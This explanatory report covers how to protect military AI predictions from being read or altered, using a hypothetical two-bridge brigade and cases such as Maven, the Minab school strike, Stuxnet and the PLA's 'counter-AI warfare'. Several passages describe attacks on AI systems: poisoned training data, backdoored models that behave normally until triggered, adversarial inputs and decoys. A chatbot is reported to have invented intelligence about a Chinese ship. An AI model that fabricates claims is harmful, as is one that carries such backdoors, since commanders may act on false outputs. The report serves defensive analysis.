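# Keeping military AI predictions secret and unaltered

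## How an AI prediction reaches a commander and what protecting it means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to estimate where an enemy will move, recognise vehicles in drone video, rank targets and compare plans. In this report, a prediction is any forecast, classification, ranking or recommended course of action on which a commander may act. Protecting a prediction means keeping it from people who should not have it and making sure the commander sees what the approved system produced. An adversary with access to a prediction can plan around it or, if able to change it, influence the commander's decisions. Protecting predictions draws on cryptography, computer security and the rules for handling classified information.

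The software that makes these predictions is a decision support system, which turns military data into predictions for a human who decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on hand-built decision trees. Developers now train them on data. A current system may combine image recognition, analysis of radar and radio signals, and large language models (the technology behind chatbots) that draft reports and answer questions. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) sorts the tasks that vendors advertise into awareness (what is out there), planning and execution, and prediction in the narrow sense (what will happen), and notes that a single product often does all three. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are adopting such systems, according to *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco and Bresnick,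 2026).

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017 that began by sorting drone footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that 179 separate data sources fed the system at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, in 2024, and that the number has since grown. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark them with yellow boxes on the user's screen. When the user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the available strike aircraft or weapons. The user can compare these by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. A former technology chief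 of the programme also described using language models to help analysts interpret what an adversary intends and develop courses of action in response.

The United States used Maven heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system existed. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. It also reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. According to Stanley, as summarised in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven merged radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the friendly unit best placed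 to strike, and generated a course of action that specified the munitions.

These figures measure the pace of recommendations, not how often they were right. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that leaders mistook speed and scale for victory. But pace and spread make predictions harder to protect, whether or not they are right. When a system has 100,000 users, someone can read a prediction on any of a great many screens, and staff who handle hundreds of recommendations a day have little time to notice that one has changed.

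### A brigade with two bridges

In a much smaller, hypothetical case, a brigade of a few thousand soldiers is defending a river with two bridges. At 0200, its decision support system predicts a 70% chance that the enemy will cross at bridge A by 0500 and a 30% chance that they will cross at bridge B. The brigade has one reserve to place, and an enemy who could read or reverse the prediction would gain by crossing at the bridge without the reserve.

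The prediction starts with sensors and reports. A drone films bridging vehicles on the road to A, a patrol reports engine noise, and a listening post intercepts a radio call. An enemy can learn where the brigade is looking by tapping the drone's video link, and can change the prediction by parking decoys on the road before any computer processes the data. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* lists misleading inputs like these, including spoofed sensor data, as one way to compromise such a system.

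The observations then go into databases, where they join older records: maps, the load each bridge can bear, the last known position of enemy units. Someone who can read these databases learns more than the forecast, because the records can reveal which sources the brigade has, and someone who can change them can shift an enemy battalion's recorded position by ten kilometres with one edit. Records can also be wrong without enemy interference. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at a site in the Iranian city of Minab that US databases listed as military. It had become a primary school. The analyst flagged this in a tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry.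 The correction never reached the people planning strikes, and missiles hit the school on the first day of the war.

Next the model computes the 70% and the 30%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) divides the integrity of an AI system into that of its input data, its model and its output, and an attacker needs to break only one. Someone who corrupts the training data or alters the finished model can change the answer without touching any record or network message. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a tampered model that behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, which makes the tampering hard to find by testing. Small changes to the input may also be enough. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional commission that relatively small ones can make statistical AI produce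 substantially different outputs (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Anyone who controls the computer can also read the prediction before the network software encrypts it, since the model ordinarily works on unencrypted data in the machine's memory.

The forecast travels from the computer by cable, radio or satellite to the brigade headquarters, and perhaps to its battalions and the division above it. Cryptography is most effective at this stage, when an enemy with an antenna can record the message and one with a transmitter or access to a relay can try to alter it, delay it or resend it later.

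The receiving computer decrypts the message and displays it on a screen. A visitor can then read it over an officer's shoulder, and malicious software on the terminal can swap the two bridge letters after every cryptographic check has passed. Even without an attack, the display software can change what the commander learns, for example by showing "bridge A" in red and leaving out the percentages.

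In the last step, a staff officer summarises the forecast aloud, the commander makes a decision, and orders go out. Those orders reveal much of the prediction, because anyone who sees the reserve driving towards A can guess what the brigade expects.

### Four properties of a protected prediction

Security engineers break "protected" into separate properties, because a message can have some of them and lack the others.

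Confidentiality means that only authorised people and machines can obtain the prediction. If the brigade broadcasts its forecast unencrypted, with a valid signature and the correct time, every battalion can confirm where it came from, when it was sent, and that nobody altered it, but the enemy can also read the forecast and confirm the same things.

Integrity means that the prediction has not changed since the approved system produced it. Secrecy does not guarantee integrity, because some forms of encryption let an attacker alter a message without being able to read it. For example, headquarters could receive a forecast that names the wrong bridge, even though the attacker never read the original.

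Authenticity means that the prediction comes from the source it names. A neighbouring brigade may well have its own bridge A. If someone forwards that brigade's forecast word for word under a header that names this brigade's system, the text is still secret, current and exactly as an approved system wrote it, but it is about a different bridge on another river.

Freshness means that the prediction is current, not an old one sent again. Suppose the enemy records the encrypted message sent at 0200. At 0400, new reports lead the system to favour bridge B, and the enemy retransmits the recording. The enemy can do this without knowing what the message contains. The message is still confidential, unaltered and from the brigade's own system, but it is two hours out of date.

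Textbooks usually list availability alongside confidentiality and integrity. Villa and colleagues define it as keeping the system running and undegraded for its legitimate users. Availability can conflict with the other two goals. For example, a headquarters that rejects every flawed message is safe from forgeries but may also miss a forecast it needs.

### The cryptographic tools

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of bits, can recover it. In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver share one key. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt.

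Encryption alone does not protect integrity, as one common symmetric design shows. The sender's device uses the key to generate a stream of secret bits, S, and combines it with the message, M, to produce the encrypted text C = M ⊕ S. The operation ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The receiver generates the same S and computes C ⊕ S to recover M. But flipping any bit of C flips the same bit of the recovered M. An attacker who knows the message format can therefore locate the bridge's letter and change an A to a B without learning the key.

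A cryptographic hash function turns a message of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character of the message gives a very different value, and nobody has published a practical way to find two messages with the same SHA-256 value. If the headquarters gets the hash by a route it trusts, it can hash the message it received and compare the two hashes to detect any change. But if the hash travels over the same link as the message, an attacker who controls that link can replace both, because computing a hash requires no secret.

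A message authentication code (MAC) solves this problem with a shared key. The sender computes a short tag from the key K and the message M, t = MAC(K, M), and attaches it to the message. The receiver repeats the computation and rejects the message if the tags differ. Without K, an attacker has no practical way to produce the right tag for a changed message. However, everyone who holds K can make valid tags, so if ten radios share a key, a valid tag proves that one of them made the message but doesn't identify which one.

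To create a digital signature, the sender uses a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the corresponding public key can verify the signature. Forty units can therefore check the brigade system's forecasts without being able to forge one. The receiver needs to know that the public key really belongs to the brigade's system, and usually learns this from a certificate, a statement signed by an authority that both sides trust. Signatures and authentication codes do not hide a message's contents. Authenticated encryption hides the contents and adds a tag, so that the receiver's device decrypts a message only if nobody has altered it.

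None of these tools detects the 0400 replay, because an exact copy of a valid message also carries a valid tag or signature. To show that a message is fresh, the sender includes the time, a running count, or a random number the receiver has just supplied, and computes the tag or signature over both the message and this value. The receiver then rejects any message that is too old or already seen.

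### An unaltered prediction can still be wrong

A valid signature on the 0200 forecast shows which system made it and that it arrived intact, but not whether it is right about where the enemy will cross. Even if the system is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events it rates at 70% happen 70% of the time, the enemy will cross at the other bridge in about 30 of every 100 such forecasts. Probasco and colleagues distinguish predictions that rest on physical laws, such as how a shell will fragment, from predictions about human choices, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. In their view, no system can remove the uncertainty about what the enemy will do. They add that analysts have adequately validated few of the military models that go beyond physics, so a commander may not know whether events rated at 70% actually happen 70% of the time.

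The Minab strike is the gravest known case of an AI output that was false but unaltered. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) relays officials' account to Bloomberg that the outdated record went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. The missiles killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Accounts differ on who or what failed. The officials blamed overreliance on Maven, along with bad intelligence and old imagery. Palantir answered that there was no evidence of a fault in its software, and the sources behind Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* pointed to people working from outdated information. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. In all these explanations, the error came from an outdated record and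 involved no enemy tampering, so a digital signature on the recommendation would have passed verification.

The case also shows the limits of freshness as a technical property, since a target list can be one minute old and still rest on a seven-year-old record. The targeting platform apparently flagged the age of the intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated built-in warnings to check it again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

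Sometimes the model itself introduces the falsehood. During the same war, a special operations analyst used a chatbot that invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. The resulting report nearly led US forces to board the ship (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). Officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation (Mehta, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*). Encryption and signatures would have delivered the false report unaltered. Someone had to check the claim against other evidence to catch the error, and the same is true of a prediction built on data that an enemy has falsified.

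### Conditions in the field

Banks and web companies use the same cryptographic tools, but over reliable networks and in guarded buildings. A brigade's radios share a narrow band, which the enemy may be jamming by transmitting noise over it. Messages arrive late, in fragments or not at all, so a scheme that needs several exchanges with a distant server before it accepts a forecast may never finish. Any bytes the scheme adds to a message also increase its transmission time.

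An enemy who captures a radio or tablet may get working keys as well as stored predictions. Until the brigade notices the loss and replaces the keys, the enemy can read what the unit reads and perhaps send messages in its name. The Pentagon's plans would give an enemy more equipment to capture. It wants secure computing packed into containers "at the edge for the warfighter", as James Mazol, a senior research official, told the conference that Harper covered. Computers near the front keep working when the long-distance link fails, but they are easier for an enemy to reach.

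Allies need some of the predictions too. NATO's communications agency acquired Maven in March 2025, according to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026). Allied officers hold different clearances, so a partner battalion beside bridge B may be allowed to see the forecast but not the intercepted call used to make it. Deciding what a partner may see has traditionally been slow office work. CSIS reports that Maven includes a tool, with a language model attached to a library of disclosure policies, that tracks requests and automatically sends releasable products to partner networks.

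Officers have little time to check a prediction. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days, while humans always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, doubted the value of that final decision. She told the hearing that Oliverio covered that AI in Ukraine had cut decisions from hours to minutes, and that the person who approves a recommendation often lacks the information or the time to challenge it. The brigade with two bridges nominally has three hours, but the reserve needs part of that time to drive to the river, so the officer who sees the forecast at 0200 may have only a few minutes to judge whether it is genuine, current and believable.

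## What an adversary gains by reading or changing a prediction

A brigade lacks the radio time and staff attention to give every prediction the strongest protection, so it should first rank predictions by the harm that would result if the enemy read or altered them. It should estimate the harm from reading and the harm from altering separately. The enemy would learn little from reading an automated warning of a missile it had fired, but changing that warning to a false all-clear could kill everyone who relied on it. For a report that names an informant, exposure is the greater danger, because the enemy could arrest the informant long after the report's forecast has expired.

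### What a stolen prediction reveals

The most urgent secret to protect in a forecast is what it reveals about the commander's likely move. An enemy who reads at 0205 that the brigade expects a crossing at bridge A can guess where the reserve will go before it starts moving. This knowledge is very useful to the enemy but loses most of its value once the crossing begins.

Some tactical information expires in minutes. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes a night in January 2025 at a command post in Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. The staff knew that Russian forces were listening to their radio, but they did not know which side held a particular trench, so Maurin pretended over the radio to be inside it and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and a third, unarmed person coming out of a bunker to check the trench. This response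 revealed that the Russians held the position.

A prediction can also show what the brigade's sensors can see. If the forecast mentions bridging vehicles on the road to A at 0130, the enemy learns that something is watching that road and can send the next column another way. The information stays useful until the sensor moves, which may be days or weeks later.

Blind spots take longer to fix. The enemy knows where its own units are, so it can find the system's errors by comparing stolen predictions with their actual positions. If thirty stolen reports list every tank except those under one type of camouflage net, the enemy learns that the net works. That knowledge stays useful until the developers retrain the model or the brigade gets a different sensor, which typically takes months. Maurin, who now runs a decoy company, notes that a system trained on confirmed examples of a fake signature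 will recognise it, so retraining can fix such a blind spot.

Of the things a prediction can reveal, its sources stay sensitive longest. An enemy that reads a forecast quoting an intercepted call learns that one of its radios or codes is unsafe. If it then changes the code, the brigade's side may lose years of future intercepts. Exposing a source may do harm even if the enemy decrypts the message long after the forecast itself is out of date. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. One request, for AI to test encryption methods, apparently named MISTY1, a cipher that the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. They infer that the PLA may want to read old collections of encrypted material as well as current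 traffic.

### The pay-off at two bridges

Suppose the commander always sends the reserve to the bridge with the highest forecast probability of an enemy crossing, here A at 70%. The decision succeeds if the enemy crosses at the bridge where the reserve is.

| What happens | Where the two sides go | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes with the forecast | The reserve goes to A, and the enemy crosses there in 70 cases out of 100 | 70% |
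| The enemy reads the forecast and can switch freely | The reserve goes to A and the enemy always crosses at B | 0% |
| The enemy swaps the two bridges in the report | The reserve goes to B, and the enemy crosses there in 30 cases out of 100 | 30% |
| The commander has no forecast and tosses a coin | The reserve goes to either bridge with equal chance | 50% |

The coin toss is a useful benchmark because however well the enemy understands the commander, they have only a 50% chance of guessing the choice, as long as nobody sees the coin or follows the reserve.

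In this example, swapping the forecast does less damage than stealing it, because the attacker swaps the bridges without reading the message. The original forecast is wrong in 30 cases out of 100, and in those cases the swap accidentally corrects it. An enemy who could both read and rewrite the message would do more damage. It knows which bridge it plans to cross, so it would make the forecast name the other one every time, reducing the defender's chance of success to 0%.

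The forecast is worth using only if it beats the coin toss, which succeeds 50% of the time. Let r be the chance that the enemy reads the forecast and exploits it. Every exploited reading ends in failure, so the chance of success is 0.7 × (1 − r), which is above 0.5 only if r is below 2/7, or about 29%. Now let a be the chance that the enemy swaps the bridges. The chance of success is then 0.7 × (1 − a) + 0.3 × a, or 0.7 − 0.4a, which is above 0.5 only if a is below 50%. The limit is lower for reading because an exploited reading reduces the chance of success from 70% to zero, while a swap reduces it to 30%.

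A brigade that faces both risks can tolerate less of each. If the enemy never both exploits and swaps the same forecast, the condition becomes 0.7r + 0.4a < 0.2, where r is the chance that the enemy reads and exploits the forecast and a is the chance that the enemy swaps it. With a 20% chance of exploited reading, the tolerable chance of a swap drops from 50% to 15%.

At the break-even point, the forecast is no better than a coin flip, so an acceptable risk has to be far lower. A 10% chance that an adversary reads and exploits the forecast reduces the chance of success from 70% to 63%, which removes more than a third of the forecast's advantage over a coin flip.

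The limit for reading rises with the forecast's accuracy. For a forecast that is right with probability p, the limit is 1 − 1/(2p), which is 44% when p is 90% and 17% when p is 60%. The limit for blind swapping stays at 50% for any forecast better than chance, because greater accuracy increases the forecast's benefit and the loss from a swap in the same proportion.

Detecting altered forecasts limits the damage they do. If the headquarters notices every altered forecast and tosses a coin instead, its chance of success is 0.7 − 0.2a, which never falls below 50%. The enemy can still deprive the commander of the forecast. Reading has no comparable remedy, because a copied message arrives unchanged.

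### If switching bridges is costly

The 0% figure depends on an enemy who can change bridges at will, but a real enemy may already have its bridging vehicles on the road to A. Let s be the chance that an enemy who planned to cross at A can get to B in time after reading the forecast. The brigade's chance of success is then 0.7 × (1 − rs), which is better than with a coin as long as r × s is below 2/7. If s is 50%, the limit for r rises from 29% to 57%. If s is below 29%, the brigade does better with the forecast than with a coin even when the enemy reads every message.

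The time the enemy has to react largely determines s. An enemy who reads the forecast at 0205 has almost three hours to turn its column around, compared with half an hour if it reads the forecast at 0430. Keeping the forecast secret for two or three hours may therefore be nearly as good as keeping it secret permanently. But an enemy who cannot switch may still shell the reserve's route or postpone the crossing, and the calculation does not include these responses.

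It also assumes that the brigade doesn't know the enemy is reading its messages. A commander who did know could leave the forecast for A on the network and secretly send the reserve to B, where it would meet the enemy that had switched its attack there. Maurin's radio call exploited an eavesdropper in the same way. Once the enemy suspects the trick, it stops working, and neither side can do better than guess.

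The remaining assumptions are easier to relax. If an undefended crossing at B would be more than 7/3 times as damaging as one at A, the commander should guard B despite the forecast, and an enemy who read "70% A" would wrongly conclude that the commander was guarding A. If the system's 70% forecasts come true only 55% of the time, the limit for exploited reading falls to 9%. A brigade that has not adequately validated its system cannot tell which limit applies.

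### Why a commander may not notice an altered forecast

People can check some predictions before acting on them. If a model labels an object as a tank, an operator can look at the picture. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, contrasts this with plans, forecasts and assessments of enemy intent, which nobody can verify in advance. Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was right, since a plan that failed may have been the best one available.

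In the example of the two bridges, one failure is weak evidence that someone is swapping forecasts. Suppose the commander thinks there is a 5% chance that someone is swapping every forecast, and the enemy then crosses at the undefended bridge. This happens 70% of the time with swapped forecasts and 30% of the time with sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the commander's suspicion should rise from 5% to about 11%. After three such failures in a row it would be 40%, so bad luck would still be a more likely explanation than an attacker. An enemy who swapped only one forecast in ten would be even harder to notice, because the success rate would fall only from 70% to 66%, a difference that could easily occur by chance over a few dozen forecasts.

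### False readings at Natanz

Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, hid an attack among ordinary failures. It targeted the enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of fragile centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed. The centrifuges broke so often that a few more failures would not have looked like sabotage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency who put the failure rate as high as 10% a year.

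Langner (2013) analyzed the Stuxnet code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* and found two different attacks. The earlier one infected the controllers of the system that protected the centrifuges against excess pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and played them back in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. The control-room screens and the automatic alarms received the recording. The plant's control program kept running, but it worked from false inputs and its commands no longer had an effect.

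The later attack, from 2009, sped the rotors up from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later it slowed them to 120 and brought them back up. This version suspended the control program, so the speeds stored in the controller stopped updating and any screen that displayed them would have kept showing the normal figure. Many accounts say that it also replayed recorded values, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

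The 21-second loop contained genuine readings from the right sensors, but it presented old readings as current. Encrypting the cable to the control room would not have helped, because the malware was inside the controller where the readings entered the system. Langner thinks the staff might have heard the speed attack if they had taken off their protective headsets, since 164 centrifuges were slowing almost to a stop. He also argues that the attackers deliberately avoided destroying hundreds of centrifuges at once, because the engineers would then have found the cause.

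Stuxnet is firm evidence that an attacker can deceive the people in charge of a machine about its state, but how much damage the deception did is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security found that at least 11 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, in one part of the plant had a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010. Langner cautions that nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected and that the plant's troubles in 2009 could have had another cause.

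### Drone video in Iraq

The best-known case of an enemy reading sensor data took far less skill. Militants in Iraq used $26 off-the-shelf software to watch live video from US Predator drones, which sent it over an unprotected link, as Gorman, Dreazen and Cole reported in *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009). One of the programs, SkyGrabber, came from a Russian company. One of its developers said it was meant to pick up music, photos and videos that other people were downloading, according to AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009).

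US forces discovered the problem in December 2008, when they captured a Shiite militant whose laptop contained recorded drone video. They found more video on other laptops in July 2009. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds* reports that they had known about the weakness for more than a decade but assumed their adversaries could not exploit it. In the bridge example's terms, they had set r close to zero based on a guess about the enemy's skill. The fix was slow because adding encryption to a ten-year-old system meant upgrading several components that connected the drones to the ground. By December 2009, the Pentagon said it had fixed the problem.

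Officials found no sign that the militants had taken control of a drone or disrupted its mission. But they said that anyone with the video might know which roads and buildings the Americans were watching, so a raid could lose its surprise, according to Route Fifty's *Military Predator video intercepted by Iraqis* (2009). The reports identify no raid that failed for this reason, so they establish that the militants were watching the video but not how often they could act on what they saw.

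### Chinese writing on "counter-AI warfare"

Neither precedent involved AI. The fullest public record of a major military planning to attack AI systems concerns China. *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Singer and Graham, Defense One, 2025) describes how the PLA trains its troops to deceive enemy AI models as well as enemy soldiers, under the name "counter-AI warfare". The PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, set out the idea in May 2025 and recommended attacking an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power together.

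Attacks on data include feeding in junk or corrupted examples and changing a vehicle's engine vibration or how it appears to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Attacks on algorithms use inputs crafted to exploit a model's weak points. Proposed attacks on computing power include physical and cyber strikes on data centres and links, or creating enough electromagnetic noise to keep the enemy's computers busy processing useless signals.

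In a PLA night exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, one side used AI-assisted targeting to destroy what appeared to be the other side's artillery. Many of the targets were decoys, and the attackers gave away their own positions by firing on them. The attackers had lost more than half of their fire units by the time the referees stopped the exercise.

The exercise shows intent and practice, but it is poor evidence of what would happen against a foreign system. Both sides belonged to the PLA, the PLA reported the result, and the account does not separate the AI's errors from those of the people using it. Maurin, who has a commercial interest in decoys, saw a fake radio call deceive human soldiers, but he describes the effect of decoys on automated classifiers as a proposal that he has not observed.

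Chinese publications are an uncertain guide to Chinese capability. For *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Wang, Lathrop and colleagues at the research organisation RAND reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers with links to the PLA. They warn that academic writing may not reflect what units do. They found conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up battlefield decisions, but no concrete application. The procurement requests that Probasco and colleagues collected are closer to practice. One is for an AI communications-monitoring system that might find and correlate enemy transmissions. But many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and a request does not show that anyone delivered a working product.

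Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors in the same literature also fear that an enemy will deceive China's own AI with fake signals, maps and videos. In June 2026, *PLA Daily* warned of a "severe threat" from models that alter facts to suit their users' biases, according to *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026). Some of the writing on counter-AI warfare may therefore describe the PLA's fears as much as its capabilities.

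The attacks described in *PLA Daily* are mostly meant to corrupt or disable an enemy's AI, and few involve reading its outputs. Yet the public evidence of China's capability is stronger for reading. Probasco and colleagues cite the cyber campaigns known as Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon as signs that China already monitors US telecommunications. Civilian networks are easier to enter than encrypted military ones, but a planner who prepared only for the published attacks would neglect the risk of an adversary reading predictions.

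### Ranking predictions by harm and lifetime

A prediction has to stay secret for as long as the enemy could use anything in it, including the sources it mentions. An altered prediction usually does its damage when someone acts on it, so the level of protection against tampering should depend on how serious that action is and whether anyone can check the prediction first. But a false entry in stored records can distort every later prediction until someone corrects it.

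A military operation can be well under way before anyone checks the intelligence behind it. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) relays CNN's account that aircraft were already in the air and personnel were preparing to board the Chinese ship when the military found the chatbot's error. An enemy able to insert a similar report could have set off the same operation.

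The table below applies these principles to a brigade, using an illustrative, unofficial scale. For secrecy, level 1 covers predictions whose exposure would do little harm. Level 2 covers those whose exposure would do serious harm that ends within days or moderate harm that lasts for months, and level 3 covers serious harm that lasts for years. For integrity, a false version of a level 1 prediction would waste time or supplies. At level 2, the brigade could lose an advantage, but staff can normally check the prediction against the original data. At level 3, people could die or the brigade could lose its position, and staff may have no time or means to check the prediction.

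A message takes the highest secrecy level of anything it contains. The bridge forecast needs level 2 on its own, but level 3 if it quotes the intercepted call, so removing the quotation makes it much easier to share.

| Prediction | Harm if the enemy reads it | Harm if the enemy alters it | How long it stays useful to the enemy | Secrecy level | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which trucks will need repair | Slight: hints at the brigade's readiness | Mechanics prepare the wrong parts | Days | 1 | 1 |
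| Warning of an incoming missile | Slight: shows that the brigade detected the launch | Troops fail to take cover | Minutes | 1 | 3 |
| Forecast of the crossing, without sources | Serious: the enemy avoids the reserve | The reserve goes to the wrong bridge | Hours | 2 | 3 |
| Ranked list of targets | Serious: the targets move or set an ambush | A strike hits the wrong place | Hours to days | 2 | 3 |
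| Archive of vehicle identifications | Moderate: shows which camouflage works | Analysts misjudge the enemy's strength | Months, until retraining | 2 | 2 |
| Assessment of enemy intent that identifies an informant or intercept | Serious: the brigade's side loses the source | The commander prepares for the wrong attack | Years | 3 | 3 |

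## Deciding who may see each prediction

### Classifying what a model produces

The secrecy levels in the table above rank harm within one brigade, and computers elsewhere would not recognise them, so the brigade needs an official classification to share a forecast more widely. In the United States, the White House's *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009) defines three levels by the damage that disclosure could reasonably cause: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Only designated officials may assign one of these levels to a new kind of information. Everyone else classifies derivatively. For example, an analyst who summarises secret reports copies their markings onto the summary, lists the reports, and keeps the summary secret for the longest period that applies to any of them.

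A forecast resembles such a summary because the model condenses images and reports into one statement. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the US government, told agencies to apply the existing orders to AI systems and barred staff from entering classified information into systems connected to unapproved networks (ISOO, 2026). Its notice has no rule for classifying what a system produces. In 2024 the head of a Pentagon task force on generative AI said the group had to finish a classification guide for language models before it could declare its mission complete (DefenseScoop, *CDAO developing 'classification guide' for large language models*, 2024). No finished guide seems to be public.

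The existing rules require a named or otherwise identifiable person to be responsible for every derivative marking, but nobody can personally mark hundreds of forecasts a day. An official could approve the marking rules in advance, and software could then apply them. Each forecast would carry a record of the rule used and the official responsible for it.

The software can work out what a forecast inherits. Suppose each source has a level, a set of special handling restrictions and a set of countries that may receive it. The forecast then takes:

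- the highest level among its sources;
- every handling restriction that applies to any source;
- only those countries that may receive all the sources.

This works only if the software records everything the model read. A report that the model never quotes may still have moved the forecast from 60% to 70%, so it counts as a source.

### Compilation

Inheritance gives too low a level when harmless facts combine to reveal a secret. A fuel delivery time, a road closure and a list of drivers recalled from leave may each be unclassified, but together they can show that the reserve will move at 0300. The White House order allows officials to classify such a compilation if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not, and that connection itself merits classification. The US Department of Defense manual *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025)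 applies the same reasoning to Secret items that become Top Secret together. A large quantity of data in one place does not by itself justify a higher level. Officials must also record their compilation decisions in a guide, in enough detail for other staff to apply them.

AI strains this system because armed forces buy it to find connections that people have missed. Ahmadi, Green and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Too Smart for Their Own Good?*, warned that a language model can deduce things that no document in its collection states. The model's classification may then rise so high that its intended users can no longer use it. A guide covers only the combinations that its writers thought of. *TACTICS* (2015), a design for military networks, had already described detecting sensitive combinations as a substantial research challenge. Software can therefore set a minimum classification by inheritance,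 but a person still has to look for new secrets in outputs that combine many sources.

### Labels and how they stay attached

The classification must be in a form that a computer can process. NATO's standard for this is STANAG 4774, which defines a confidentiality label. Isode (2026), a company that sells military messaging software, shows a sample label from a multinational trial in 2025. The label identifies its security policy, gives the classification as SECRET and lists Australia under "Releasable To". It also gives the label's creation time and a review date nine years later. A bridge forecast without sources could be due for review the next morning.

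The policy matters because two countries may apply different rules to information marked "secret". A policy file lists the valid combinations of classification and release, and can map another country's labels to local ones, as Isode explains.

A label does little good if someone can move it to another message. STANAG 4778 covers the binding between label and data, and NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) describes its aim as a consistent way to categorise bindings of various types and strengths. A simple binding puts the label and a reference to the data in one package. A cryptographic binding adds a digital signature over both. If an attacker changes SECRET to UNCLASSIFIED, or keeps the label and replaces the forecast, the signature no longer verifies. But the signature does not show that the label or the forecast is correct, so if the brigade's software assigns the wrong label, the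 signature will still verify.

The standard also allows separate labels for separate parts of a message, so a conclusion can be SECRET while the sentence about the intercepted call is TOP SECRET. Software can then remove that sentence for readers without TOP SECRET clearance.

A server that does not enforce labels can still show a labelled forecast to anyone. Encrypting each item and releasing the key only to users who satisfy its label would give stronger protection, but allies have not yet agreed how to do this. *Convergence of NATO & CCEB DCS Standards* (Kille, 2026) reports that early in 2026 the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) aligned their labelling and access rules with NATO's. Kille, Isode's chief executive, describes the joint plan for encryption as still emerging after a meeting in May.

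### Checking each request

When an officer opens a forecast, the server compares its label with the officer's attributes, such as clearance, nationality, unit and current task. Engineers call this attribute-based access control. A brigade's rule might be to allow access only if all of the following hold:

- the officer's clearance is at least as high as the classification;
- the officer has approval for every handling restriction;
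- the officer's country is on the release list;
- the officer's current task requires the forecast.

The last condition reflects the legal requirement that a person have a "need to know" as well as a clearance. A label alone is not enough to determine who has that need, because an officer guarding another river may have the right clearance and nationality but no reason to know where this brigade's reserve is going.

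Attribute rules can express almost any policy, which also makes them easy to get wrong. *enclawed* (2026), a security design for AI assistants, therefore checks a fixed hierarchy of classification levels first and uses attributes only for finer restrictions. It describes attribute rules as harder to verify formally and liable to drift. This order is sensible for a brigade because a badly written rule about units or tasks cannot then show a Top Secret forecast to someone cleared only for Secret. Such access control is hard to get right in practice, and the US Army criticised the access control in a prototype of its own command system.

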